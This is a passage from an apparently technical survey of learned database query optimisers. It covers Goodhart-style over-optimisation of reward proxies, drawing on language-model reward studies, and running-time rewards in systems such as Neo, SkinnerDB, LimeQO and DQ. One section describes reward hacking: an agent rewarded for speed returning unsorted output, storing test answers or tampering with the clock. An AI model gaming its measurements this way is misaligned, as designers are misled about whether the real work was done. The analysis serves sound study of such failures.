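An agent that misses the plan with the lowest estimated cost may do better if that plan is actually slow. In the earlier example of four plans, choosing the plan with the second-lowest estimated cost instead of the lowest saves 68 seconds under cost model Z but adds 68 seconds under model Y. An agent's errors help only when they happen to offset those of the cost model.

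A more promising idea is that some optimisation of a proxy may improve the true result, while too much makes it worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements of answers are expensive, so they used a large neural network's scores as the true reward. They trained smaller networks to predict which of two answers the large one would score higher, and used the smaller networks' scores as proxies.

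One way to optimise a proxy is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Choosing the cheapest of n random plans is the same procedure. Gao and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning, and measured how far each moved the model from its original behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

where π₀(x) and π(x) are the probabilities of answer x before and after optimisation. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with n.

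With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward closely followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. Both formulas rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the curve for reinforcement learning at log d = α/β − 1. As an illustration, setting α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n gives:

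| Answers compared | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain in true reward comes early, and the later decline is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, led to higher true rewards. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its original behaviour than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but the two methods gave similar true rewards at equal proxy scores. Penalising the KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training early.

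Random errors alone do not necessarily cause a decline. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward rises with the proxy score. The fraction of the apparent gain that is real is

Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

In the earlier example, true costs varied by a typical factor of 4 and estimates were off by a typical factor of 2. On a base-2 log scale the variances are 4 and 1, so four-fifths of the apparent saving is real, however many plans the planner compares. A decline must have some other cause, such as errors that are larger for bad plans than for good ones.

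### When more search starts to do harm

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the case of unequal errors. They suppose that the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a normal distribution. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, best-of-n improves at first. As n grows, the highest scores come increasingly from incorrect answers. The two groups' highest scores are roughly level when

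n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation for correct (c) and incorrect (w) answers.

The earlier example with some unreliable estimates has this form. Good plans cost 100 and have exact estimates, while bad plans cost 400 and have estimates typically off by a factor of 2. On a base-2 log scale, the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations are 0 and 1, so the formula gives e², or about 7 plans. This is too pessimistic. Calculated directly, the chance that the planner picks a bad plan passes one half only when there are about 30 bad plans. Yano and colleagues describe their formula as an approximation, and it overstates how extreme the best score is in small samples.

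*Whether or Where?* (2026) turns the formula into a rule for when to stop sampling. Because the answers are unlabelled, the rule fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the higher one belongs to the correct answers. A planner could do the same with estimated costs, but the assumption would fail if most of the lowest estimates belonged to bad plans. The paper also checks how well calibrated the highest scores are. A query optimiser could similarly run some of the plans with the lowest estimated costs and check whether they are as fast as predicted.

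The errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are more common than under any distribution whose tail shrinks exponentially. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that an agent can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward while its true reward is no better than before training, even if it stays very close to its original behaviour. The agent only has to produce an answer with an enormous error occasionally. If the answer scores t and appears with probability c/t, it adds c to the average score, and the change in behaviour becomes negligible as t grows.

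If the errors and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty leads to ever-higher true reward. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises related work in which optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the true goal's. Kwa and colleagues tested reward models that seemed to have light tails, but they doubt that the errors are independent. Best-of-n may be less exposed to heavy tails than reinforcement learning. For one broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the average proxy reward under best-of-n grows no faster than a power of log n.

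Row-count errors multiply from join to join, which tends to give them a heavy-tailed distribution. Their effect on an agent depends on how its designers turn cost into reward. ReJOIN's reward is the reciprocal of the estimated cost, so dividing the estimate by 1,000 multiplies the reward by 1,000. If the reward is minus the estimated cost, it can never exceed zero, so an underestimate can raise it only by a limited amount. Suppose one agent always picks a plan correctly estimated to cost 100. A second agent picks a plan with an estimated cost of 10 and a true cost of 10,000 a tenth of the time, and otherwise a plan correctly estimated to cost 100,000. The second agent's average reward is slightly higher than the first's under the reciprocal (0.010009 against 0.01), but far lower under minus the cost (−90,001 against −100).

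| | Average of 1/estimated cost | Average estimated cost | Average true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the good plan | 0.010000 | 100 | 100 |
| Sometimes the underestimated plan | 0.010009 | 90,001 | 91,000 |

The second agent scores slightly higher under the reciprocal reward because of one rare underestimate, although its plans cost 910 times as much on average. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward rules out the catastrophic case. Minus the cost or minus its logarithm would be a safer reward here. Neither would stop an agent from always picking the underestimated plan, because the plan with the lowest estimated cost gets the highest reward under all three.

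How much optimisation a proxy can support also depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit for proxies learned from M comparisons between pairs of answers. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Optimising beyond K ≈ log M brings no gain and risks over-optimisation. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted the results closely, though for the smallest proxy, log M without the square root fitted about as well. By either formula, each further gain requires many times more data.

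PostgreSQL's cost formula does not come from such comparisons, so this limit does not apply to it directly. It is more relevant to a learned cost model, which probably cannot support a search through millions of candidates if it was trained on a few thousand measured plans.

### Stopping early

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for over-optimisation outside language models. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, and paired each true reward with proxies that differed from it by varying amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a cost model would cause a decline.

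In their geometric explanation, each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. While training moves through the inside of the shape, improving the proxy also improves a sufficiently similar true reward. When training reaches a side, it has to move along that side, and the new direction may improve the proxy while reducing the true reward.

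Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping before this can happen. It requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, which measures how differently they rank policies. Training stops when

(gain in proxy reward) / (distance the policy moves) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

Until then, every true reward within the angle θ is still improving. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the environment, because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If θ is too small, the rule can fail to prevent a decline. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from some evaluations of the true reward, which for a database would mean measuring running times.

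Stopping early helps only if training produces good policies before bad ones. Gao and colleagues began with language models that already gave sensible answers, but ReJOIN begins with nearly random join orders. For about its first 8,000 queries, its plans cost more than PostgreSQL's. DQ needed about 30 training queries to match the lowest-cost plan among 1,000 random ones, and 60 to 80 to become competitive with good search methods. Stopping either early would mostly have produced bad plans.

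An agent could instead begin by imitating PostgreSQL, but an exhaustive planner's plans already have the lowest estimated cost, so further training on estimated cost could not improve on them. Stopping that training early would leave the agent with the planner's mistakes. It is therefore more useful to ask whether some stage between random choice and exhaustive search gives faster plans than exhaustive search does.

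### An experiment on query plans

The experiments by Gao, Karwowski, Aouad and their colleagues did not involve query plans, so they do not answer that question. Leis and colleagues' comparison of search methods comes closer to answering it, and exhaustive search mostly did best. But they compared different methods instead of varying how much one method searched, and they judged the plans by recalculated cost instead of running time.

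Best-of-n sampling would allow a more direct test. For each query in the Join Order Benchmark, a researcher could generate 100,000 random plans, calculate their estimated costs and put them in random order. For every n, the chosen plan is the cheapest of the first n. It changes only when a new plan has a lower estimated cost than all those before it, which happens on average

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100,000 ≈ 12

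times, counting the first plan. Running about 12 plans would therefore show how the running time changes all the way from n = 1 to n = 100,000.

Repeating this with ten random orders for each of the 113 queries would take about 13,700 runs, or at most nine and a half days on one machine with a 60-second timeout. The researcher should report the median and the slowest queries as well as the average, because a few plans that time out could dominate the average. The researcher should also run the exhaustive planner's plan for each query as the end point of the curve.

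If running time keeps falling as n grows, thorough search is worthwhile despite the cost model's errors. If it falls and then rises, the cost model is being over-optimised, and the lowest point shows how much search is useful with that model. Repeating the experiment with true row counts would show how much of any rise comes from wrong row counts and how much from the cost formula. Yano and colleagues' analysis suggests that a rise is most likely for queries whose bad plans have the least reliable estimates, such as queries with many joins over correlated columns.

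The same test could include a learned agent. The researcher would save copies of the agent during training on estimated cost, and run each copy's plans for queries it had not trained on. The fairest comparison would be between plans with similar estimated costs, because Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning gave similar true rewards at equal proxy scores. If the agent's plans ran faster than best-of-n plans with the same estimated costs, its way of learning would partly protect against the cost model's errors. If they ran equally fast, any benefit from using the agent would come only from optimising estimated cost less.

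## What goes wrong when running time is the reward

An agent rewarded for short running times can learn that a plan is slow even if its estimated cost is low. But running time is hard to learn from. Marcus and Papaemmanouil identified three obstacles: the reward arrives late, it is not a sum of rewards for individual joins, and it takes longest to collect for bad plans.

### Late, non-additive and unevenly priced rewards

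A database can measure a plan's running time only after the whole plan has finished, so on the Join Order Benchmark (JOB) the agent typically gets one reward for about eight decisions. In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) link this to two patterns they saw when training learned optimisers on JOB. For some queries, the agent settled on a plan slower than PostgreSQL's. For others, its plans improved and then got worse, because training had not consistently reinforced the good early decisions.

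One solution is to start from a complete plan. *FOSS* (Zhong, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes the plan that PostgreSQL chose and lets an agent change it one step at a time, by swapping two tables or replacing a join operator. Each step produces another complete plan, which the database can time. For one JOB query, two changes cut the running time from 100.67 to 0.27 milliseconds.

The second obstacle arises when parts of a plan run in parallel. Suppose a database runs two subplans side by side, which take four and seven seconds, and then joins their results in two seconds. The query takes nine seconds, although the three times add up to thirteen. Cutting the four-second subplan to one second would not make the query faster, but an agent that adds up the times of the joins would count it as a saving of three seconds.

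The third obstacle is that bad plans take longer to measure than good ones, whereas a video game's score takes no longer to read when the player is doing badly. Running each of the four plans from the earlier example once (2, 3, 60 and 70 seconds) takes 135 seconds, and the two worst take up 130 of them. Random join orders can be 100 to 1,000 times slower than a reasonable plan, which is why ReJOIN's first plans could not finish when Marcus and Papaemmanouil trained it on running time.

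This wide range of running times also distorts training after the plans have finished. Suppose three plans take 1, 2 and 1,000 seconds. If a network's prediction for the slowest plan is 10% too high, the squared error is 10,000. If it predicts two seconds for the one-second plan, the squared error is only 1. The network would mostly learn how slow the worst plan is, although choosing the best plan depends on which of the other two is faster. On a logarithmic scale the squared errors are 0.009 and 0.48, so the second mistake counts for more. *LOGER* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) trains on logarithms for this reason. It also divides each running time by that of the database's own plan for the query, so that short and long queries count alike.

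### Neo: starting from another optimiser's plans

*Neo* (Marcus, Negi and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that chooses join orders, operators and access paths, and learns from running times. To avoid the slow early stage, the agent starts with PostgreSQL's plan for each training query. The database runs these plans, and Neo's value network learns from the results.

The network predicts the shortest running time that a partial plan can lead to. Its training target for a partial plan P is

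min C(F), over all complete plans F on record that contain P

where C(F) is the running time of F. Suppose Neo has records of two plans that start by joining Emp to Pos and then use different operators for the second join. If they took nine and five seconds, the target for the first join is five seconds. Every partial plan therefore gets a training target, and the network never has to add up the times of separate joins.

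To plan a query, Neo repeatedly extends the partial plan with the lowest predicted running time, and stops after a quarter of a second. The database runs the chosen plan, and Neo records its running time and retrains the network that makes the predictions. As with IBM's LEO, running a plan corrects an underestimate of its running time, but Neo may never run a fast plan that the network wrongly predicts to be slow.

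After one round of training, Neo's plans could be nearly 2.5 times slower than the database's own optimiser's. After 100 rounds, its plans for JOB queries it had not trained on took, on average, 60% as long to run as PostgreSQL's. Neo also beat Microsoft SQL Server's optimiser by about 10% on JOB and on a company's dashboard queries, though not on TPC-H, an industry benchmark with artificial data. With queries running on several machines at once, Neo overtook PostgreSQL within two hours and, within half a day, matched every optimiser tested.

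Neo also learned when to rely on row estimates. Marcus and colleagues gave one network PostgreSQL's estimates as an input and then added errors to them. The network's predictions changed for partial plans with up to three joins but barely changed for larger ones, where PostgreSQL's estimates are usually poor. A network trained with true row counts relied on them for plans of every size. An agent trained only on estimated cost could not learn when to rely on the estimates, because its reward contains the same errors.

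Later tests were less favourable to Neo. In *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?*, Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger (2023) used a re-implementation because the original code is not public. Neo's developers had confirmed that the re-implementation was suitable for benchmarking. In one test on JOB, PostgreSQL's plans took about 30 seconds in total and Neo's took 93. In another, Neo roughly matched PostgreSQL on two of three sets of test queries. The test queries and probably the database settings differed from those in the original experiment, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from Neo itself.

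*Bao* (2020) compares Neo with Bao, an agent that only chooses which of PostgreSQL's operators to switch off. Neo needed about 24 hours of training to match a traditional optimiser, while Bao needed one hour. Neo eventually found better plans than Bao when the queries and data stayed the same, but it never caught up when the queries kept changing.

### What a stopped plan reveals

Marcus and colleagues also tried to train Neo without PostgreSQL's plans, stopping any plan that ran longer than a fixed limit, such as five minutes. A plan that would have taken seven minutes then earned the same reward as one that would have taken a week. After more than three weeks of training, Neo still produced worse plans than it did when its training started from PostgreSQL's plans.

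Statisticians call the running time of a plan stopped at a time limit censored, because the measurement gives only a lower bound. An agent can learn from the limit as if it were the actual running time, or treat it only as a lower bound.

Yi, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Low Rank Learning for Offline Query Optimization*, explain why the first option is misleading. Their system, LimeQO, searches for faster plans for queries that a database runs repeatedly. If the best known plan takes 10 seconds, any other plan still running after 10 seconds has already lost, so LimeQO stops it. Recording its running time as 10 seconds would teach the model that it is as fast as the best plan. (The learned optimiser in *Balsa* (2022) allows a multiple of the best known time, which makes the recorded value less misleading but spends longer on bad plans.)

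LimeQO instead penalises predictions below the limit and accepts any prediction above it. A simple loss function of this kind, for a plan stopped at time τ, is

(τ − prediction)² if the prediction is below τ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the plan stopped after 10 seconds would really have taken 600.

| Predicted time | Loss if 10 s counts as the running time | Loss if 10 s counts as a lower bound |
|---|---|---|
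| 4 s | 36 | 36 |
| 10 s | 0 | 0 |
| 300 s | 84,100 | 0 |

The first loss heavily penalises the prediction closest to the truth. On a set of queries that took three hours to run, LimeQO's neural network took half an hour of trying alternative plans to find ones that halved the total running time. Without the lower bounds, it took 0.9 hours.

Tao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Learned Offline Query Planning via Bayesian Optimization*, use a model that predicts a range of running times for each plan, for example about 8 seconds with a typical error of a factor of 2. A standard way to train such a model on a plan stopped at a time limit is to raise the total probability it gives to running times above that limit.

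| Plan stopped after | Probability the model gave to a longer running time |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 98% |
| 8 s | 50% |
| 32 s | 2% |

Stopping the plan after 2 seconds gives the model almost no new information, because its predicted running time was already longer than that. If the plan is still running after 32 seconds, the prediction was probably much too low, but finding this out takes 32 seconds. Tao and colleagues therefore set a separate time limit for each plan, based on how uncertain the model's prediction is.

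They also question whether reinforcement learning suits this kind of search. It usually penalises an agent for every slow plan it tries, which discourages risky plans that might turn out to be very fast. If the search runs on a copy of the database, no user waits for the slow plans, and only the best plan found matters.

A lower bound keeps the model from learning something false, but it doesn't show how long the plan would have taken. With a five-minute limit, the model still couldn't tell the seven-minute plan from the week-long one. This does little harm in LimeQO, which starts with a reasonable plan and only needs to know whether another is faster. An agent that starts with random plans has to learn which of its bad plans are better than others, so it probably needs more than a better loss function.

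### SkinnerDB: learning within a single query

*SkinnerDB* (Trummer, Wang and colleagues, 2019) avoids waiting for bad plans to finish by switching plans during a query. It keeps no statistics and has no cost model. It divides a query's execution into up to tens of thousands of slices per second, tries different join orders in different slices, and merges the resulting rows into one result.

The reward for a slice is the progress made in it, for example the fraction of the first table that the join order has worked through. The agent therefore gets a reward after every slice, and a bad join order takes up no more time per slice than a good one. To choose the next join order, SkinnerDB builds it up one table at a time and picks the table with the highest value of

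r + w√(log V / v)

where r is the average reward after choosing that table, v is how often the agent has chosen it, and V is how often the agent has faced the same choice. The second term favours tables that the agent has rarely tried, and w sets its weight.

Suppose one table has an average reward of 0.00002 after eight tries, and another has 0.00001 after two. With w = √2, a standard value, the scores are about 0.76 and 1.52, so the agent picks the second table, almost entirely because it has been tried less. Trummer and colleagues set w to one millionth for the main version of SkinnerDB. The scores are then about 0.0000205 and 0.0000111, so the agent picks the first table, which has the higher reward.

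Switching this often is practical only if the database can resume a join order where it left off. SkinnerDB's own execution engine follows one combination of rows at a time through all the tables, so it only has to save one position per table. Trummer and colleagues also built versions that run on existing databases, where stopping a join order loses its unfinished work. Those versions divide the tables into batches and try time limits of 1, 2, 4, 8 units and so on, spending roughly equal total time on each limit. The reward is 1 if a batch finishes within the limit and 0 otherwise.

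The table shows results on JOB without parallel execution.

| System | Total time | Slowest query |
|---|---|---|
| SkinnerDB with its own engine | 183 s | 9 s |
| The same, choosing join orders at random | 2,268 s | 332 s |
| PostgreSQL | 726 s | 59 s |
| SkinnerDB on top of PostgreSQL | 13,348 s | 840 s |
| The same, taking turns with PostgreSQL's own plans | 2,658 s | 234 s |

The engine explains part of the difference in running time between SkinnerDB and PostgreSQL. To isolate the effect of the join orders, Trummer and colleagues ran PostgreSQL with the join orders SkinnerDB had settled on. PostgreSQL's total time fell from 726 to 567 seconds, close to the 555 seconds it took with the best join orders according to true row counts.

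They also proved that, for large enough tables, the expected running time with SkinnerDB's own engine is at most about m times that of the best join order, where m is the number of tables. The proof uses a simplified version of the system and considers only plans that add one table at a time. SkinnerDB was slower than MonetDB, another database in the tests, on most queries because frequent switching adds overhead. Without parallel execution, SkinnerDB still had the lower total running time because MonetDB chose very slow plans for two queries. With 24 processor cores, the totals were 105 seconds for MonetDB and 135 for SkinnerDB, which could not yet run its joins in parallel.

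### Why running time is also a proxy

A measured running time describes one execution on one machine in its state at the time. Lehmann and colleagues ran each JOB query 50 times in succession. The second run was 14.6% faster than the first on average, because much of the data was already in memory, and the third was another 1% faster. They recommend using the third run, which gives stable results but favours plans that work well when the data is in memory. A user who runs a query once a day may have to wait for data to be read from disk, and plans with many random reads can then be far slower.

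Random variation also affects what an agent learns. Neo's training target is the lowest time on record, so it also tends to be too low because of the winner's curse. If ten plans share a first join and each has a true running time of 10 seconds, with measurements typically off by one second, the target averages about 8.5 seconds.

Zhong and colleagues reduce the effect of changing system load by scoring improvements in broad bands. If the boundaries were 5% and 50%, a plan 3% faster would score 0, one 30% faster would score 1, and one 90% faster would score 2. Small fluctuations rarely change the score, but the agent also cannot learn from small improvements.

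Running times can also go out of date as the data changes. Lehmann and colleagues trained Bao on a copy of the film database with half of the films removed, then tested it on the full database. One query took 8.4 seconds, compared with 0.35 seconds when Bao had trained on the full data. Another timed out in one of four trials and was 19 seconds slower in the rest. A few queries ran faster. PostgreSQL had updated its statistics, so Bao received current inputs, but it was still choosing plans based on running times from the smaller database. The problem may be smaller for systems that store one good choice for each query, since Yi and colleagues found that the best choice usually stayed the same when the data changed.

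Even when running times are measured reliably, their sum may not reflect what users want, because a large gain on one query can hide losses on others. Marcus and colleagues trained Neo on JOB with two rewards, one based on running time and the other on running time divided by that of PostgreSQL's plan for the same query.

| Neo's reward based on | Total time saved | Queries that became slower |
|---|---|---|
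| Running time | nearly 500 s | a few, one of them by 8.5 s |
| Running time relative to PostgreSQL's | 289 s | one, by 0.04 s |

Training with the second reward saved over 200 seconds less but avoided almost all the slowdowns. Users may well prefer that result if they mainly notice queries that become slower, as Leis and colleagues observed. Neither reward specifically targets the slowest queries, which could matter most to someone with a deadline.

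Running time also doesn't measure the resources a plan uses. In the earlier example from Wu, Wang and colleagues, a query took about 19 seconds with one process and about 14 with two. If both processes were busy throughout, the two-process plan would use about 28 seconds of processor time, nearly 50% more. Rewarding shorter running times would train an agent to choose that plan, even if users paid for processor time.

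### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Lehmann and colleagues compared five learned optimisers with PostgreSQL on JOB and on queries over data from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They chose the test queries in three ways: one variant from each family of similar queries, a random fifth of all queries, or whole families. They expected the last test to be the hardest and the first to be the easiest, because in the first the agent has trained on other variants of every test query.

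PostgreSQL generally did best, but the gap depended on the test. Neo and Balsa were two to three times as fast on the random test queries as on the supposedly easiest ones. HybridQO, which combines estimated cost with running time, beat PostgreSQL on one of the tests with Stack Exchange data, but some of its plans timed out in another.

The ranking also depends on whether planning time is counted. In the test with one query from each family of JOB, plans from PostgreSQL and Bao both took around 30 seconds to run, but Bao took 8.5 seconds longer to plan. Plans from LEON, another learned optimiser, took 58 seconds to run, but LEON took about 9.6 hours to choose them. LEON requests cost estimates from PostgreSQL for tens of thousands of subplans, and a reward based only on running time does not penalise this work.

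Optimisers that trained for longer tended to do worse. Bao trained for about two hours on JOB and LEON for more than 110. The systems differ in many other ways, so this does not show that extra training harms any one optimiser. The comparison may also have disadvantaged Bao and LEON, because Lehmann and colleagues left out the 2,500 additional queries Bao had originally trained on and limited LEON's training time.

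Database settings can change the results as much as the choice of agent. Several research groups switched off two of PostgreSQL's methods for reading tables, without explaining why. Doing so made one JOB query 5.5 times as fast and slowed another by a factor of 2.4. Switching off PostgreSQL's randomised search for large queries made one query almost ten times slower. LOGER reports plans 2.07 times as fast as PostgreSQL's on JOB, but the tests ran with parallel execution turned off, so the figure may not apply to a database that uses it.

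Newer tests confirm that totals can be misleading. Lee, Sim and colleagues tested Balsa on 26 JOB queries, and it failed to beat PostgreSQL on 15. Harder benchmarks such as JOB-Complex cover a wider range of queries, but results will still depend on the training queries and the settings. *Query Optimization in the Wild* (2025) reports that companies are still hesitant to use learned optimisers, and that adding machine learning to an existing optimiser is often more feasible than replacing it.

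### Why a plan cannot skip the work

Training on measured running time rewards anything that lowers the measurement, including tricks that do not make the work faster. For example, an agent trained to write fast sorting programs might write one that returns the list unsorted, stores the answers to the test cases, or tampers with the clock. Its designers therefore have to check the output as well as the time, and the check may miss some tricks.

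An agent that chooses query plans has fewer options. Neo picks the joins and scans, but the database's execution engine carries them out under rules that guarantee the correct result. SkinnerDB needed a separate proof that its results are correct, because it merges rows from many join orders and could miss or repeat some.

| Way to lower the measured time | Available to an agent that only chooses plans? |
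|---|---|
| Return a wrong or incomplete answer | No, because all valid plans return the same result |
| Store the answers to test queries | No, because a plan must compute its answer from the tables |
| Tamper with the clock | No, because a plan contains only database operations |
| Benefit from data that an earlier plan left in memory | Yes, unless every measurement starts from the same state |
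| Use more processors or memory | Yes, unless the reward includes their cost |
| Spend longer on choosing the plan | Yes, unless the measurement includes planning time |

The agent can't use the first two tricks because the plans it chooses between are equivalent. Only its limited choice of actions prevents the third, so an agent that could also write code for the database to run might be able to use it.

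## Training on estimated cost first and running time second

An agent's plans are worst, and take longest to run, at the start of training. Estimated cost doesn't reliably show which of two good plans is faster, but it is usually accurate enough to distinguish a good plan from a terrible one, and it takes almost no time to compute. Several research groups have therefore trained agents on estimated cost until the agents chose reasonable plans, and only then on measured running times.

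### Cost-model bootstrapping

Marcus and Papaemmanouil proposed this method in 2019 and called it cost-model bootstrapping. They compare estimated cost to a robot's straight-line distance from the exit of a maze. Getting closer is usually progress, but a dead end may lie right beside the exit. The cost model is a similarly imperfect guide, and it serves as "training wheels". During the cost stage, the agent can try catastrophic plans without the database running them. Once it picks mostly good plans, its designers switch the reward to running time.

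The same paper also suggests imitating an existing optimiser, which is how Neo's training later began. An imitator learns only from the plans that the optimiser chose. If PostgreSQL never picks a nested loop for a certain kind of query, the imitator has no data on how slow one would be. A cost model can score any plan, so an agent trained on its estimates also learns about bad plans.

Unlike a shaping bonus, estimated cost drops out of the reward after the switch to running time. An agent that then tried every plan would end up with the fastest ones, whatever it had learned from the cost model. But no agent can try every plan, so the cost stage still matters because it determines where the search among measured plans begins.

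### Bringing the two rewards onto one scale

Estimated cost is not measured in units of time, so the numbers the agent receives can change abruptly when training switches to running time. In Marcus and Papaemmanouil's example, the agent's plans have estimated costs between 10 and 50 but take between 100 and 200 seconds to run. The agent treats the larger numbers as a sharp drop in performance and may return to strategies it had rightly abandoned.

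Suppose a value network has learned estimated costs of 30 for the agent's usual plan for a query and 120 for a plan the agent rejected. The database then runs the usual plan, which takes 150 seconds. After training on that time, the network predicts 150 for the usual plan but still 120 for the rejected one, so the agent switches to the rejected plan, which might take an hour.

Converting estimated costs into seconds would solve the problem, but errors in the row counts make that difficult. Marcus and Papaemmanouil instead suggest converting seconds into costs. Near the end of the cost stage, the database runs some of the agent's plans, and the designers note the lowest and highest estimated costs (C_min and C_max) and the shortest and longest running times (L_min and L_max). A plan that later takes l seconds then gets the value

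r = C_min + (l − L_min) / (L_max − L_min) × (C_max − C_min)

With the numbers in the example, this becomes r = 10 + 0.4 × (l − 100).

| Running time | Rescaled value |
|---|---|
| 50 s | −10 |
| 100 s | 10 |
| 150 s | 30 |
| 200 s | 50 |
| 1,000 s | 370 |

The usual plan now keeps its value of 30 and stays ahead of the rejected one. Because the formula is linear, it also preserves the ranking of agents by average running time. Marcus and Papaemmanouil mention that a more complex function could replace it. A logarithm, for example, would still rank the plans for each query correctly but could change which agent does best over many queries.

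The formula assumes that the recorded extremes are typical. If one of the recorded plans had taken 10,100 seconds, plans of 150 and 200 seconds would get values of 10.2 and 10.4, too close for the agent to distinguish them well. Plans faster than any on record, which the running-time stage is meant to find, can also get negative values. This is a problem under ReJOIN's reward, the reciprocal of the cost. An 80-second plan has a rescaled value of 2 and would earn 0.5, but a 70-second plan has a value of −2 and would earn −0.5, so the agent would learn to avoid the faster plan. Using minus the rescaled value as the reward avoids this.

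Changes in the data, the queries or the hardware would make the recorded extremes outdated. The formula matches only the ranges of the two rewards, so if the plan with the lowest estimated cost is the slowest, the agent still has to learn that by running it.

### DQ and RTOS: keeping what the early layers have learned

Krishnan and colleagues avoid the jump in scale by resetting the output layer of the network, which produces the final number, before training on running times. They first train DQ on estimated costs as usual. They then freeze the first two layers of its neural network, so that their weights no longer change, and give the output layer new random weights. They train this layer on the measured running times of individual joins, which PostgreSQL can record as it executes a plan.

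The idea is that the early layers have learned something general about plans, such as which tables are usually worth joining early, and the output layer only has to learn to convert this into seconds. The procedure resembles calibrating PostgreSQL's cost parameters, which changes the weights in the cost formula but keeps the amounts of work. It has a similar limitation, because if the frozen layers turn two plans into identical features, no output layer can predict different running times for them.

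Krishnan and colleagues tested this on JOB query 10c. They trained DQ on the other 112 queries, first on estimated costs and then on running times from some of those queries. They made one join in ten random so that the measurements would cover a variety of operators. After about 100 queries, DQ's plan for 10c had improved greatly.

| Source of the plan for query 10c | Running time |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 70.0 s |
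| DQ trained on estimated cost | 60.1 s |
| DQ after further training on running times | 20.3 s |

A version of DQ trained only on running times did not converge to a reasonable model, so training on estimated cost first helped. But the evidence comes from one query, which Krishnan and colleagues chose because PostgreSQL's cost model was especially inaccurate for it. Most queries have less to gain, and the new output layer could have made some of them slower.

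*When Is One Query per Template Enough?* (2026) gives some independent support for retraining so little of the network. It tests ways of adapting a learned cost model to new hardware. With 100 measured queries, retraining only the last layer gave the same errors as retraining all the weights. Adapting to new hardware is an easier task, though, because the model had already learned to predict running times on another machine.

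RTOS, an agent that chooses join orders, differs from DQ in how it represents a plan and in how it combines the two rewards. DQ's input lists the columns on each side of a proposed join, but not the order of the earlier joins that combined them. RTOS uses a tree-LSTM, a neural network that processes a join tree from the bottom up and summarises each subtree. Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) add in *Reinforcement learning with tree-LSTM for join order selection* that this design can handle new tables and columns, while an agent with a fixed-length input might have to start training again when they are added.

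Yan, Uotila and Lu (2023) explain in *Join Order Selection with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that RTOS uses multi-task learning. One network learns two related tasks, predicting cost and predicting running time, and shares what it learns between them. Training moves from cost to running time in stages. The method therefore relies on the same assumption as DQ, that features learned from cost are also useful for predicting running time.

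Yu and colleagues report that on JOB, RTOS's plans had 101% of the estimated cost of plans from dynamic programming but took 67% as long to run. If both figures describe the same plans, RTOS cut running time by a third by choosing plans with an estimated cost only 1% above the minimum. But the figures may come from different stages of training, in which case they show only that RTOS could learn from either reward.

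Resetting the output layer also erases the agent's preferences among plans. Chen and colleagues argue that an agent with a random output layer cannot use its experience from the cost stage to decide which plans to try. In their comparison of transfer methods, DQ's was among the least successful.

### Balsa: starting from row counts alone

DQ and RTOS need a working cost model. *Balsa* asks how much of one is necessary, since a new database may have an engine that can run plans years before it has a good optimiser. Its agent starts from a cost model that only adds up estimated row counts:

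C(T) = |T| if T is a single table

C(T) = |T| + C(T₁) + C(T₂) if T joins T₁ and T₂

Here |T| is the estimated number of rows in the table, after any filters, or in the result of the join. A join of 10,000 employees with 50 ranks that produces 10,000 rows costs 10,000 + 10,000 + 50 = 20,050. The cost is the same for a hash join and for a nested loop without an index, even though the nested loop would compare 500,000 pairs of rows. The model contains nothing about operators, disks or memory. The row counts come from PostgreSQL's estimator, even when Balsa is learning to plan for another database.

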